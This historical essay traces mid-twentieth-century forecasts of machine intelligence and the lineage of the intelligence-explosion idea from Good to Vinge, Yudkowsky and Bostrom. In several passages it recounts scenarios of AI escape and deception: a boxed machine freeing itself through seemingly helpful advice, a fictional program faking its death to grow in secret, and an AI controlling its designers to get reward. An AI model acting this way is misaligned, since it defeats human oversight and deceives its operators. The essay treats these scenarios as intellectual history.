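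Other researchers were more careful. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines could do much thinking of military significance on their own. He wanted to use the interval for a partnership in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In 1963 Claude Shannon expected remarkable advances from programs like Simon's within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated neural networks, because even with ten billion artificial neurons nobody would know how to connect them.

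Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on artificial intelligence gave no date for achieving it. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to say so, so any list of dated predictions from the period probably makes the field look more confident than it was.

### A machine with an IQ of 150

A survey can include cautious experts as well as confident ones. In 1963 and 1964 Theodore Gordon, a consultant to the RAND Corporation, and Olaf Helmer, who worked there, ran the best-known survey of the decade. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The experts never meet, so nobody defers to a good speaker or a famous name.

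For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of them were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the 82 into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 to 15 people per panel answered each one.

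In the opening round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and reduced the replies to a list of 49. They then asked each expert how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods, and used the answers to work out the year by which that expert gave it an even chance of having arrived. The median of these years became the panel's forecast, and the range covering the middle half showed how closely the panel agreed. In the later rounds they sent disputed items back with the majority's view, asked dissenters for their reasons, and finally showed those reasons to everyone.

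The automation panel's list included "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". At least a quarter of the answers to this item were "never". Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was ambiguous, so in the next round they asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with the middle half from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

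Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can help experts agree. But they had also replaced the question with an easier one. A machine that passes an IQ test may not be able to run a company, make a scientific discovery or design another machine. The panel's first question described something much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the experts did not agree on the answer.

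An even chance is also a weak forecast. Gordon and Helmer asked several panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident that a development would have happened, and found that it was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. At that ratio, the 90 per cent year for the IQ machine would be around 2011.

Some disagreements remained after all four rounds. The science and automation panels both considered a direct link between the brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence, the idea behind Vinge's story about the chimpanzee, published in 1966. The science panel's median date was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to "never" in one panel and from 1985 to 2600 in the other. Other forecasts were too cautious. Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's look back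 at the survey, that the experts expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, about 80 years later than it did.

### Extrapolating to the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute relied more on trends than on votes. Muehlhauser (2017) calls the book one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener thought computers would probably match or surpass some of people's most human-like intellectual abilities by 2000. If this proved impossible, they thought, that would be one of the century's most important discoveries. But they put "true" artificial intelligence on a list of less likely possibilities, rather than among the hundred innovations they considered very likely.

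An article by the two men also appeared in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), next to one in which Fred Charles Iklé asked whether anyone could evaluate social predictions. Technical predictions are easier to evaluate. After 2000, Richard Albright had judges check the hundred innovations, and they found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

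Kahn and Wiener forecast computer power especially well, expecting it to grow by at least five orders of magnitude before the end of the century. The fastest computer of 2000 did about 5 trillion arithmetic operations a second, compared with about 3 million for the fastest of 1967, a gain of about six orders of magnitude. Yet no machine of 2000 could hold an ordinary conversation. Good had thought that cost was the main obstacle to getting from a machine of ordinary ability to one of genius, but a million times more computing power did not by itself produce even ordinary ability.

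### What Minsky may have said to *Life*

The boldest forecast of the period appeared in November 1970 in *Life*, an American magazine with millions of readers. In an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". Darrach reported that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

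The quotation attributed to Minsky describes an intelligence explosion with a timetable, though the machine teaches itself instead of designing a successor. Minsky denied saying it. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach never saw it demonstrated, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit.

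Still, only the dates in the quotation conflict with what Minsky had published. In *Scientific American* in 1966 he had predicted a rapid evolution of programs that could improve themselves, and in 1967 he had predicted that the field would reach its goal within a generation. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977. The recollection may be accurate, but it isn't enough to establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Darrach could have added his own dates to an idea that Minsky held.

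### Sixty-seven researchers

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. They also estimated when the field would produce significant industrial uses and contribute to the study of the brain. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Donald Michie reported the results in *Nature*, but according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, he said little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself.

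About 27 per cent expected human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years and 42 per cent after more than fifty years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The people closest to the work were much less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest, although by 1972 they had seen many early hopes fail.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record opinions. As a reason for caution, he noted that a few equations described everything in the world of the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back. A robot that went to the tobacconist and back would have a much harder job, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet. Michie thought researchers were close to a primitive working model that could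 plan, perceive and recover from its mistakes. He left open how long it might take to get from there to near-human ability. He considered the ability to draw general lessons from examples central to intelligence, and said researchers understood it least.

| Year | Who | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
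| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | Not by 1980, and still not true of all physical work |
| 1960 | Air Force study group, cited by Licklider | Machines do much military thinking on their own | 1980 | Not by 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | Within his lifetime | Not by his death in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | An explosion in science | 1978 | Not by 1978 |
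| 1964 | RAND's automation panel | A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Programs that could attempt such tests in ordinary English came in the 2020s |
| 1967 | Kahn and Wiener | Computers match or surpass some human-like abilities | 2000 | True of chess and some other narrow tasks |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence substantially solved | Within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
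| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not by 2004 |
| 1970 | *Life*, quoting Minsky, who denied it | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Not by 1978 |
| 1972 | 67 researchers | Adult human intelligence | 27% by 1992, 32% by 2022, 42% later | The most cautious group came closest |

All the forecasts that machines would have general ability before 2005 were too early, most by decades. As of late 2026, much of what the forecasters described exists. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete about half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR also found that the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested at coding and optimisation. AI systems have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians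 for generations, and they already help to build their successors by writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Minsky's 1967 prediction that few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines fairly describes 2026 but was badly wrong for the 1990s. Simon's prediction also covered manual work, most of which people still do. When Grace examined the 1972 poll in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), almost three quarters of its forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. If today's systems count as human-level, the researchers who chose twenty to fifty years were a few years early, and those who chose more than fifty were right.

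### What the public thought

In 1963, when few Americans had ever used a computer, Robert S. Lee of IBM surveyed about 3,000 adults across the United States. Interviewers asked whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers, and Lee looked for statements that people tended to accept or reject together. He published the results in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution".

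Lee found two main groups of statements. One described the computer as a beneficial tool that helped science, business and the space programme. The other described it as an awesome thinking machine that could think like a person, might be smarter than people, and was strange and rather frightening. The two attitudes were statistically independent, so how useful someone thought computers were did not predict whether they found them frightening.

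Lee's interviews took place two years before Good published his best-known paper and five years before HAL appeared on screen, so neither the paper nor the film created the image of the awesome machine. Historians have tended to blame journalists for that image. C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that newspapers had misled the public with metaphors such as "electronic brain", while computer scientists tried to correct them.

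Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, disagree that scientists were so innocent. They studied *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, because researchers in the field wrote for both. They gathered about 1,240 articles from the first and 600 from the second, and chose roughly a hundred from each for close reading. They found three habits that kept the idea of the thinking machine alive.

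Writers borrowed words from the study of people and animals. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report on a robot with a sense of touch. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny told readers of *Scientific American* that a normal human being is like a universal machine, since either can learn to do anything given enough time. His comparison gives no estimate of that time, which a forecaster would need.

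Writers also responded to the failures of the time by predicting future successes. An article in 1964 predicted that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of British cities. Another, in 1960, suggested that cybernetics might help to cure cancer because cancer could be described as an error in a control system, though describing it this way doesn't give doctors a way to correct the error.

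The third habit was argument. Sceptics wrote for the same magazines throughout the period, and Natale and Ballatore think their attacks helped keep the subject in public view. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as the brain, built from vacuum tubes, would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Readers could take this as proof that thinking machines were impossible, or as a sign that building them only required smaller parts.

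Natale and Ballatore call the thinking machine a "technological myth", by which they mean a story that gives people a shared picture of what a technology is for, whether or not the picture is accurate. Their method can show which ideas recurred, but not how many readers believed them. Lee's survey, however, suggests that the public had absorbed the picture by 1963.

### One giant machine

People usually imagined a single machine, or one on each side of the Cold War. It was enormous and belonged to a government or a major laboratory. Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and novelists put theirs inside mountains, under continents or on the Moon.

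This was a sensible extrapolation from the computers of the time. Engineers used a rule of thumb, named after the American computer scientist Herbert Grosch, that a computer's power grew as the square of its price. A $10 million machine would therefore do as much work as a hundred $1 million machines, at a tenth of the total price, so anyone who wanted the most powerful mind possible would put all the money into one machine. The rule failed once cheap microprocessors arrived in the 1970s. Today's most capable systems still need vast data centres, but private companies run many copies of them at once for more than a billion users.

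Some people expected machine intelligence to take forms other than a giant machine. RAND's automation panel expected teaching machines and robots that collected rubbish, and Licklider wanted a computer that worked alongside each user. Michie's 1972 discussion group at Lake Como expected separate networks for telephones, electricity, traffic, banking, police and hospitals to merge into systems that ran whole cities.

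People also expected to see the machine themselves. Simon, Minsky and Good all chose dates that fell within their own likely lifetimes, and the 42 per cent of researchers in the 1972 poll who thought they would probably not live to see it are a useful reminder that this was not the only view. (A forecast that the forecaster will live to see is more exciting to make and to read, which may help to explain why the early dates are the ones people remember.)

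Many expected machines either to solve humanity's worst problems or to replace people. The researchers Darrach consulted supposedly agreed that machines could end war and poverty, while Clarke expected people to become obsolete and did not mind. Simon was again an exception, because he thought machines would change people's jobs but people would still need to work.

### Who asked how to control it

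Gordon and Helmer ended their forecasts with warnings about war, the unequal distribution of resources, the social effects of automation, and eugenics. They did not warn that people might lose control of intelligent machines, although their questionnaire had included the possibility that computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. They were surprised that some experts thought of computers as "colleagues" instead of servants or slaves.

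The automation panel was worried mainly about jobs. A third of its members expected social upheaval. The panel rated ten remedies for unemployment, favoring retraining and education for leisure and thinking little of laws to protect household jobs from machines. Automation was already a political issue, and in 1964 the US government set up a national commission to study its effects on employment. Because the panel started from current problems, it was likely to think of unemployment first. Simon's account of which jobs people would keep is limited in a similar way, because he assumed that people would still decide what the machines were for.

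Good and Cade did ask who would control the machine, as did Wiener in his dispute with Samuel. Hardly anyone in the field had written about the danger by the early 1970s, but concern was more common among researchers than their publications suggest. One question in the 1972 poll was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie reported that about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". This is limited evidence of concern, since ticking a box takes little thought, and a respondent who expected human-level machines in a hundred years could call the risk substantial without feeling any urgency. Most respondents also thought that success would enrich human culture.

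The Lake Como group feared that city dwellers would come to depend on systems too complex to understand. It suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. These practical proposals did not depend on knowing when a superhuman machine would arrive.

McCarthy had thought about self-improving machines before he joined that group. He wanted people to understand intelligence first and then program computers accordingly, rather than let a system improve itself in ways its makers did not understand. He thought the second approach could be dangerous without precautions. He argued that if designers built a machine to make them press a reward button, controlling them might be easier for it than pleasing them. In 1972 he considered all existing work of this kind too primitive to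 be a threat.

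## Did today's idea descend from the 1960s, or was it worked out again?

In the years after 1970, few people who wrote about machines cleverer than humans referred to Good, but most serious writers on the subject now do. The idea may have reached later writers from the 1960s through a handful of readers and a good deal of science fiction, or they may have worked it out for themselves and looked for predecessors afterwards. The answer differs from one writer to the next.

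### Good's readers after 1970

The clearest and earliest borrowing is in "The Ignorance Explosion", which Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, published in 1974. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Lukasiewicz wrote that survival "may depend" on this, or that the machine "may take over and render the human race redundant". The wording is so close that he must have read Good or somebody who quoted him.

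Lukasiewicz also changed the meaning by putting the danger in the same sentence as the hope. He added that a merely intelligent man probably could not predict the effects of such a device, though he could not resist speculating. Vinge later became famous for making much the same point.

Hardly anyone else took up Good's argument in print. The *AI risk bibliography draft*, a reading list compiled in 2012, has only five entries after Good's 1965 paper through Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), and Good wrote two of them. The list leaves out Lukasiewicz, so it may well have missed others.

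Good's 1970 paper, which explained why people might be unable to switch the machine off, had even less effect. Its brief fame came from a few details he let slip about his secret wartime work with Turing. A reader who went through the literature in 2012 concluded that nobody had yet cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence. The first article to do so would be *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which Muehlhauser (2012) wrote with Anna Salamon. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a chapter of the same book, cited it too. One reader could easily have missed a citation, but a gap of about 42 years is still remarkable for a paper that called for an association to study the danger.

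The 1965 paper did better, with 312 citations listed by April 2026 in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. That is about five a year since it appeared, but the total doesn't show when the interest began. Crossref counts only references that publishers supply, so it probably undercounts older ones, and some of the 312 may cite the paper for Good's theory of memory and meaning.

### Other people reach the same place

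Meanwhile, other writers arrived at parts of the argument. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, finds ways to improve its own intelligence, then fakes its death so that it can grow stronger in secret. Ryan's program comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the machine minds in Heinlein's and Ellison's fiction, which arose by accident.

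Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, published a different version of the idea in 1985, which Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals while human engineers designed them. If machines as able as those engineers took over the work and ran on each new processor, they would finish each round of design in half the time of the one before. Chalmers points out that this is logically independent of Good's argument, since the machines could get faster without getting more intelligent. Even the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, a critic of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1987 that if anyone could create it, the first successes might lead swiftly to superintelligence.

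Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people have very little choice about building them. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus, an asteroid or something worse will strike, and only a large and capable culture can deal with it. Since bigger disasters are rarer, he thought a culture that grew quickly enough had some chance of surviving forever.

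Moravec's reasoning is sound up to a point. A civilisation with a constant 1 per cent risk of extinction each century has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand centuries. If growth halves that risk every century, the civilisation has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. But the argument works only if building the machines adds less risk than it removes.

Good had also tied human survival to building the machines early, but Moravec's list of dangers and his reasoning about growth are his own. Nothing in the passage shows that he had read Good. He did know at least one 1960s portrayal of machine intelligence, since he later claimed that HAL in the film *2001* reflected Minsky's ideas.

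### How Vinge came to quote Good

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He told Wired (2012) that Minsky took part in the conference and that the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan were on the panel. It occurred to him there that if anyone built a machine equal to a human, things would soon be very different, because people would no longer supply the creative impetus.

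Vinge put this idea into print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage and lists no earlier use. Vinge compared the change to the centre of a black hole and wrote that it already haunted a number of science fiction writers. He said that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to keep the world intelligible. He credited nobody in the passage and used none of Good's vocabulary.

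Vinge added Good to his account ten years later. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled that when NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". He found von Neumann's remark about a singularity in Ulam's memorial article. He didn't say when he found Good's paper, but it may well have been during the same search.

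In the 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine must be docile. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper but not to Good, who had written about human extinction in 1959 and 1970. Vinge probably knew only the 1965 paper.

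Vinge's essay contains stronger evidence that he had not read Good's 1970 paper. Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A minute of the masters' time would give a prisoner nearly two years to think. In the version that Muehlhauser's timeline quotes, the prisoner eventually offers "helpful advice" that incidentally sets him free. The machine in Good's 1970 paper escapes in the same way, by recommending which operators to hire. Vinge would have had good reason to quote that story if he had known it.

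Vinge wrote that recognition of the cataclysm spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel its concrete impact. He said they felt "an opaque wall across the future", but that phrase describes his own trouble writing a sequel better than it does the novels of the 1960s.

Vinge did remember older fiction, however. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he listed Good's paper and Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* as accounts of what would happen if artificial intelligence research succeeded (Vinge, 2005). For the alternative, in which people connect themselves to computers, he listed Poul Anderson's 1962 story and Vinge's own story about a chimpanzee.

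According to Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, Vinge's essay was hugely influential among novelists, many of whom used it as the starting point for their own stories. The word "singularity" had already begun to lose its meaning. In 1989 a story in *Analog* defined it as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This definition is close to what von Neumann had in mind and doesn't require a superhuman machine.

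### From a mailing list to the philosophers

The Extropians, a loose group of enthusiasts for life extension, space travel and superhuman intelligence, started an email list in 1991. In September 1996 one member asked whether a machine a million times faster than a human brain could change a society's attitudes and policies by making suggestions that seemed very reasonable, while appearing perfectly decent throughout. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, replied that he did not doubt that it could. They had arrived at the plot of Good's 1970 paper some sixteen years before anyone is known to have cited it.

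Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was one of the list's most active members. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote unprompted to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, to explain that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful. He has said that he knew how he would spend his life as soon as he read a page on which Vinge described trying "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and finding himself falling into an abyss. Vinge had made that extrapolation in the chimpanzee story and its sequel.

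This is the best-documented line from the 1960s to the present. It runs from a story that Campbell bought and another that he rejected, through Vinge's reflections on them, to Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on artificial intelligence that improves itself. Good has no part in it, and his phrase arrived later. By 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and associated the "intelligence explosion" school with Good. The Singularity Institute took its name from Vinge's word, but its literature used Good's phrase, discussing when "the intelligence explosion" would occur and how to make its consequences good.

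Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the institute in 2011, has said that he read Good's paragraph before he had heard of the singularity, and that it affected him much as Vinge's page had affected Yudkowsky. So at least one leading figure got the idea directly from the 1965 paper, although by then many people were quoting its main paragraph.

By 1998 the Extropians knew that Good was still alive and thought him worth consulting. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, Minsky and Freeman Dyson, all of whom Kubrick's crew had interviewed for the abandoned prologue to *2001*. Thirteen people replied, including Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher. There is no sign that Good did. A reply from him might have surprised the list, since his note replacing "survival" with "extinction"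 dates from the same year.

Academic philosophers came to the subject late. In 2010, Chalmers called Good an eminent academic whose article was "largely unappreciated at the time", and wrote that most of the later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He divided Good's argument into premises so that critics would have to say which was false. The premises include that people will build a machine of human-level intelligence, that a machine cleverer than any human will soon follow, and that far cleverer machines will soon follow that.

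Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters", which include disasters, deliberate prevention and disinclination. The old joke about the computer that would not design its own replacement is an example of disinclination. He cited Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" as a fictional forerunner, but named no 1960s fiction as one.

Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). Miles Brundage wrote in a review that the topic had until then been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books such as Barrat's. Bostrom quoted Good's paragraph near the start and wrote, more carefully than most, that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials.

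### Inherited or found again?

The case that today's idea descended from the 1960s rests on the fiction as much as on Good. In his 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, Minsky warned against programs that make themselves more and more powerful. His examples of machines whose goals go wrong included HAL, the computer in Jones's *Colossus*, and the villain of Vinge's story. Minsky had helped with Good's 1962 anthology, advised Kubrick, and published his own version of the argument in 1966. If Vinge heard of Good's idea by word of mouth before 1983, Minsky is the most likely source, though no record shows that they discussed it.

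The case for rediscovery is that people kept finding the idea without Good's help. Campbell had written much of it down by 1935, when his story "The Machine" described a machine that improved itself faster and faster. Vinge told Blaschke that the idea "arises very naturally" and that people who think about technical progress reach it "for the most part independently". He had an interest in saying so because he is best known for the idea, but he freely credited von Neumann, Good and Anderson, and the order of his own publications supports his claim. Chalmers also recalls becoming interested in these ideas as a student, before he first heard of the singularity in 1997, though he doesn't say what prompted him.

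Later histories can make the descent from Good to Vinge look more direct than it was. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that Good first put forward the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper and that Vinge "draws heavily" on his formulation. But Vinge had published his idea of the singularity ten years before he quoted Good, and Good had already described the explosion in 1959.

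The evidence therefore suggests that later writers worked out the argument again but inherited the name. Even a writer who reached the argument independently of Good could have been influenced by other ideas from the 1960s. Vinge had read science fiction for years before he sold a story, and Campbell bought his story about the chimpanzee. Nobody can say how much of the argument Vinge worked out alone and how much came from stories about thinking machines.

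Some of this could still be settled. Letters are the best evidence, as the Kubrick archive shows, because they prove who wrote to whom and when. Library records could show whether Vinge or Solomonoff borrowed the 1965 volume of *Advances in Computers* before writing on the subject, although borrowing a book doesn't prove that anyone read the right chapter. Recollections help most when people recorded them before Good became famous for the idea. The early Extropian messages might also show who introduced Good to the list and when, but members had agreed to keep them private. Muehlhauser thought this agreement covered all messages before 1998, until another reader found some from 1996 and 1997 in a public archive.

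Wording is another test of whether a writer got the idea from Good. His readers tend to pick up his odd expressions, such as "ultraintelligent" or "the last invention", as Lukasiewicz did, while someone who reached the idea alone will probably describe it in other terms, as Vinge did with his black hole.

### What the quotations leave out

In his 2013 book on the subject, Barrat complained that people who quote Good almost always leave out the opening sentence about survival and the condition that the machine be docile. He left out the condition himself when he first quoted the paragraph, then restored it. He was right about the opening sentence, but people include the condition more often than he thought.

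| Who used Good's words | Opening sentence on survival | Condition that the machine be docile |
|---|---|---|
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Reworded as "may depend" | Replaced by a warning of takeover |
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes |
| Chalmers, 2010 | No | No |
| Barrat, 2013 | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes |
| Burden et al., 2023 | No | Yes |

Chalmers ended the quotation at "need ever make", but he didn't ignore the danger, since he went on to discuss at length how people might survive a singularity. The condition is more likely to disappear in paraphrase. In *Positive visions for AI*, an essay that asks for more hopeful thinking about the technology, Rudolf and Florence report Good as saying that AI is the last invention humanity ever needs to invent. This leaves out the condition and turns his warning into a promise.

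Barrat's next book, published in September 2025, is called *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. The subtitle describes Good's ultraintelligent machine but leaves out his idea that it could design its successors.

The heads of AI companies often use the idea without naming Good. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman of OpenAI described researchers using AI to speed up their own work as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The following month Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that his company's systems had begun, slowly, to improve themselves.

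Both men described a period in which people and machines improve the machines together, which Good left out of his argument. Good said little about how quickly AI might improve before the first ultraintelligent machine. Altman kept a version of Good's condition, but he wrote that people should first solve the problem of getting AI systems to do what we collectively want, whereas Good expected the machine to explain how to control it.
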